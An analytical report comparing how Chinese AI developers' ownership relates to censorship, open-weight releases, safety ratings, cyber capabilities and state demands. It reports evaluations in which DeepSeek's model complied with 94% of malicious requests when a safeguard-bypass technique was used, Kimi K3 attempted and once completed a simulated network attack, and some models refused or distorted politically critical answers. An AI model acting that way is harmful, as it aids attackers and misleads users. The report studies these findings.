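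DeepSeek's result is more informative because it indicates that a developer doesn't need a state shareholder to censor heavily. DeepSeek had no known state shareholder when Pan and Xu tested its model in 2025, yet the model refused more than a third of the questions. About 22% of its answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 8% for ChatGLM and 6 to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

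The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, compared models from DeepSeek and Moonshot in late 2025, measuring how many of the Party's talking points each model's answers agreed with. The two companies' models scored about the same in Chinese, although Moonshot then had a Cayman parent and mostly private investors, while DeepSeek belonged to Liang and his colleagues. In English, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored only 7%.

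*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on requests involving political claims. It compared how often each model complied when the claim was benign and when it was critical of China, using criticisms that also appear in mainstream Western reporting. Ten models complied at nearly the same rate for both. DeepSeek's V4 Flash complied with 96% of the benign requests and 18% of the critical ones.

| Measure | DeepSeek | Moonshot | Zhipu |
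|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in Chinese (Pan and Xu) | 36% | – | 10% |
| Agreement with Party talking points in Chinese (CAISI) | About 26% (R1-0528) | About 26% (K2 Thinking) | – |
| Drop in compliance on claims critical of China (*InfoOps Bench*) | 78 points (V4 Flash), 55 points (V4 Pro) | 64 points (K3) | – |

DeepSeek's two V4 models are 23 points apart, and each is closer to Moonshot's than to the other. CAISI called DeepSeek's R1-0528, from May 2025, the most censored Chinese model it had tested, so the original R1, released four months earlier under the same owner, must have been less censored.

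Both companies have also blocked questions before the model could answer. Moonshot's service rejected 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts in *InfoOps Bench*. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 on 646 sensitive topics through DeepSeek's own service, and some prompts returned only an error message about risky content.

Shared training text may explain part of the resemblance. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a "Chinese government alignment" feature, a pattern of internal activity, in both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The feature could come from deliberate training or from text that both models learned from. Fortune (2026) describes research suggesting that China's controlled media also influence American models through their training data, though the research found no sign that Beijing had deliberately manipulated them.

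### Publishing the weights

Founder-controlled, state-backed and listed developers have all published the weights of leading models.

| Model | Owners at the time | What happened to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | Liang and colleagues | Published |
| Zhipu GLM-5, February 2026 | Public and state-linked shareholders, a month after listing | Published |
| Zhipu GLM-5.3, August 2026 | The same kinds of shareholder | Delayed because of hacking risk |
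| Moonshot Kimi K3, July 2026 | Private, with state-linked funds joining | Published under a restrictive licence |
| Alibaba's top Qwen 3.6 model, 2026 | Public shareholders | Withheld |
| Alibaba's top Qwen 3.8 model, 2026 | Public shareholders | Published |

Zhipu and MiniMax kept publishing model weights after listing on the stock market, even though shareholders could object to giving away a product. According to The Star's *ByteDance, Zhipu jolt China's AI model race ahead of New Year* (2026), Zhipu's GLM-5 became the top-ranked open model on the benchmarking site Artificial Analysis on its release. MiniMax published the weights for M2 in October 2025, before its listing, and for M2.5 in February 2026, after it.

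The clearest exception is Alibaba, which offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the most likely reason was commercial. Alibaba's cloud business can serve many users and sell them other services, whereas a start-up short of chips struggles to serve users while it trains its next model, and publishing the weights lets other companies run the current one. Alibaba reversed course with Qwen 3.8 without a change of owner, which also counts against ownership as the explanation.

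Moonshot's licence shows that the company is trying to earn money from an open model. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls the terms restrictive, and Webster reports that Moonshot sought a share of the revenue from outside companies that run its models. Investors preparing for a listing could have wanted these terms, but so could any founder with large computing bills.

State policy has favoured open release at all of these companies. Cheung and Wang argue in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that Beijing supports open release partly to make up for scarce computing power and partly to give domestic chipmakers a model to optimise for. They expect a system in which developers release basic models freely, submit the most advanced ones for security review and keep the most sensitive inside China.

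In July 2026, the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss curbing overseas access to their best models, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), an American think tank. The most restrictive option was to bar public release. The three companies have little in common in their ownership, but all have advanced models.

It is too early to tell from DeepSeek's record whether outside investors make a difference. CAISI evaluated V4 in May 2026, before the company's first funding round closed, and called it the most capable Chinese model to date. The investors who joined in June also have no voting rights with which to change DeepSeek's policy.

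### Safety practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most direct comparison of safety practice. In July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The companies included Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, but not Moonshot or MiniMax. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

| Area | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F |
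| Current harms | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- |
| Overall score | 0.88 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | 0.47 (F) |

Zhipu and Alibaba have very different shareholders but nearly identical scores. DeepSeek, the only unlisted company of the three, scored lower, which could mean stock exchange disclosure rules encourage openness about safety. But Zhipu's overall grade fell from D to D- between the winter and summer editions, even though it went public in between. DeepSeek's grade fell from D to F in the same period, before it took outside money.

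The Future of Life Institute found that none of the three had published a safety framework, a document setting out which risks a company would not accept and what it would do about them. It attributed their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own choices. It found Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers, but Zhipu had promised to publish such limits when it signed the Seoul commitments, and it broke that promise. Elon Musk's xAI and France's Mistral also received an F, so poor ratings are not limited to Chinese companies or those with state investment.

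Tests of the models show similar results. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported in 2025 that when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. On average it reached step 17 of 32, while Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached step 11. This difference reflects hacking ability, so it doesn't show that Zhipu is the more careful company.

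Moonshot then reduced the risk in its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice tasks while keeping general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It planned to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November.

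The reduction was modest. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model had scored only 33%, so even the filtered model was much better at hacking.

Moonshot's motive for filtering its data is uncertain. A week before the release, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. Moonshot must have started filtering before that draft came out, though it may have expected such rules. It had also just filed for a Hong Kong listing, which a cyberattack traced to Kimi could have disrupted.

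Zhipu had made a similar choice two months earlier under quite different ownership. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Zhipu offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and admitted that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. Both rivals became more cautious as their models got better at hacking and officials grew more worried about it.

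There is little evidence on MiniMax. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, from the Beijing safety group Concordia AI, put DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax in one group, whose risk scores rose early and then fell. It found that OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had stayed at low risk. The pattern differs more between Chinese and American developers than between Chinese developers with different kinds of owners.

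CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, tested two DeepSeek models, nine of Alibaba's and four of Zhipu's in July 2025. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT rated nine of the 15 as medium risk. Most of the reported results are given without the model's name, which limits how closely the developers can be compared.

### Travel limits and domestic chips

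Some state demands reach a company without involving its shareholders at all. The evidence for them ranges from published rules to anonymous reports.

| Demand | Evidence | Companies named | Their public answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit bans to protect industrial or technological security, September 2026 | Published national rules | None | – |
| Permission before AI staff travel abroad, 2026 | Unnamed sources | Alibaba, DeepSeek | None known |
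| Training on Huawei chips, 2025 | Unnamed sources | DeepSeek | None known |
| No more purchases of one Nvidia chip, 2025 | Unnamed sources | Alibaba, ByteDance | None known |

The exit rules apply to the whole population. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that they took effect on 15 September. Bloomberg's account of how officials treat AI staff is less certain because its sources were anonymous. According to the Ukrainian site Internetua's summary, the authorities had limited foreign travel by leading specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, since early 2026. By late September, they also required the spouses and children of some executives to get permission even for short trips. Sing Tao Daily (2026) links these wider limits to the new exit rules.

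When the travel limits began, Alibaba had public shareholders around the world, and DeepSeek had no outside investors. Officials therefore seem to have chosen whom to restrict for what they know rather than for who owns their company. Bloomberg's sources said the government regards top engineers as strategic assets, and that Meta's purchase of Manus had made it more afraid of losing them. Liang controls nearly all of DeepSeek's votes, but that would not let him travel if an official refused permission.

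The reports about chips also rely on anonymous sources. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and that the company went back to Nvidia's chips for training after repeated technical failures. A month later the newspaper reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. If the first report is right, DeepSeek tried to comply but was not forced to keep training on Huawei's chips when that failed.

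DeepSeek may want to depend less on both suppliers. The *Digital Rights Report* (2026), from the human rights group HRIC, mentions reports that DeepSeek is developing its own chip for running models. Moonshot, by contrast, has been accused of having access to Nvidia's GB300 chips despite American export controls. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* attributes the allegation to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who is a named source but also an official of the government that wrote those controls.

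Zhipu best fits the idea that state shareholders lead developers to use domestic chips. In January 2026 it released GLM-Image, an image model it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. But Zhipu had been on the Entity List for a year by then, so it had good reason to use Huawei whoever its shareholders were. Chip shortages affect its rivals too. Visitors to China reported in Lawfare that nearly every AI researcher they met said their company lacked enough advanced computing power.

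### Does DeepSeek serve the state?

The best-known case that ownership explains how the developers behave is *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which the US House Select Committee on China published with bipartisan support in April 2025. The report called DeepSeek a profound threat to American security. It said that the company's app sends users' data to China, that its model censors answers as Chinese law requires, and that DeepSeek appeared to have built the model with stolen American technology and American chips.

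The charge about data is partly well documented, because DeepSeek said in its own privacy policy that it stored users' data in China. The committee went further and said in its press release that DeepSeek covertly passes Americans' data to the Communist Party. Storage in China makes that possible but does not show that it happened. DeepSeek is not known to have answered the committee in public. China's foreign ministry had said in February 2025, after other governments restricted the app, that Beijing never requires companies to collect or store data illegally.

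HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report* also lists a technical connection between DeepSeek and China Mobile, which Washington has designated as a Chinese military company. The connection existed 19 months before China Mobile bought a stake in DeepSeek in November 2026, so if it gave the state influence, that influence did not come from ownership.

The censorship charge against DeepSeek is accurate, but the same law covers its competitors. The committee says DeepSeek alters or suppresses up to 85% of responses on sensitive subjects (Taipei Times, 2025), but that figure depends heavily on which questions testers ask. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions in Pan and Xu's broader set. Copying American models or obtaining restricted chips would be serious if proven, but either would help DeepSeek as a business as much as it would help the state.

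American officials have also accused companies with other kinds of owners. They allege that Alibaba and Zhipu have military ties, which both companies deny, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Analysts who study the developers' decisions tend to find more independence, within limits that Beijing sets. Webster points out that the government could stop any Chinese company from publishing weights but has not done so, so the companies can decide for commercial reasons. He also notes that they build some political discipline into the models before release. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) describe a diverse group of open-weight developers and urge policymakers to look closely at how people use the models.

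Cheung and Wang give the state a more active role, since they think Beijing wants open release for its own purposes. Their view is hard to distinguish from Webster's while the government and the companies both favour publishing. A founder's independence would be tested if officials told a developer to withhold a model it wanted to release. Webster expects officials to do so only if they see a security risk that outweighs the benefits of openness and that they can't reduce in another way. Even Liang, who controls DeepSeek, would have no right to defy such an order.
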